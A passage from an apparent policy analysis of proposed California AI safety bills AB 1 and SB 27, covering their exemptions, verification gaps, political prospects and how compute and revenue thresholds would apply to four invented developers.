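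- Each developer could choose how to count its operations, and one with many types of chip would have more room to pick a flattering method.
- Independent checks of the computing figures would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

They recommend removing or revising the exemption. Removing it seems right, because the spending test already limits the bill to a handful of very rich companies, and there is little reason to let them avoid the rules through their choice of model size. The 18 months without independent checks are a harder problem, because a cap that nobody verifies mainly restrains honest companies.

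### First reactions and the bills' prospects

Mowshowitz expects opponents to call both bills regulatory capture. He replies that the meaningful restrictions apply only to the leading laboratories, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at a disadvantage. They would be at a disadvantage to smaller companies, but not to a covered rival that has no customers.

Microsoft has taken a position close to the bills without endorsing them. Newsweek reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wants governments to define "the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027, and that the company called for graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research in a white paper. Given these positions, Microsoft can hardly object to such limits in principle, though it can still dispute SB 27's numbers.

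Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsors both bills, and Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a coauthor of AB 1. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, would decide whether to sign them. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that Becerra supports new AI measures, though that doesn't commit him to signing either bill. Legislators also have more drastic bills before them, including SB 11, an outright moratorium.

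According to *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026), the session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. SB 27's restrictions are meant to start on 1 April. New California laws normally take effect the following January, so that date would require an urgency clause and a two-thirds vote in both houses, rather than the simple majority an ordinary bill needs.

Bonta has not waited for either bill to act. White reports that he has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, alleging that the company failed to secure and monitor its models during testing. Bonta argues that existing laws already apply to AI companies. These general laws have no compute or revenue threshold, so they can cover a developer of any size, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

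### The tests applied to four developers

The four companies below are invented, and computing costs $1 per 10^18 operations.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Yearly research spending | Largest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large laboratory | $8 billion | $6 billion | 5 × 10^26 operations, $500 million |
| Cash-rich startup | None | $600 million | 2 × 10^26 operations, $200 million |
| Efficient laboratory | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | 6 × 10^25 operations, $60 million |
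| Distiller of others' models | $40 million | $30 million | 8 × 10^24 operations, $8 million |

All the research spending of the first three goes to models above 10^25 operations.

The largest gap in current law is that it doesn't cover the efficient laboratory, which earns four times SB 53's revenue figure and may be close to the frontier. The laboratory has none of the law's developer duties because the revenue test applies only to companies that have already crossed the compute line. AB 1 and SB 27 would both cover it. AB 1 is also the only test since SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act that would put heavy duties on the cash-rich startup. SB 27 would not apply to that startup until its spending passed $1 billion.

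None of the tests covers the distiller. A threshold low enough to cover a model that cost $8 million to train would also cover a great many harmless ones, so lowering the thresholds again isn't a good solution. The designation power recommended earlier could cover the distiller, or the state could require large developers to watch for customers who collect their models' outputs in bulk.

| Test | Large laboratory | Cash-rich startup | Efficient laboratory | Distiller |
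| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Full duties | Full duties | None | None |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Full duties | Full duties | None | None; its model counts as a frontier model, but the company is too small |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act since March 2026 | Heavy duties | Light duties | None | None |
| AB 1 (pending) | Heavy duties | Heavy duties | Heavy duties | None |
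| SB 27 (pending) | Research limits | None | Research limits | None |
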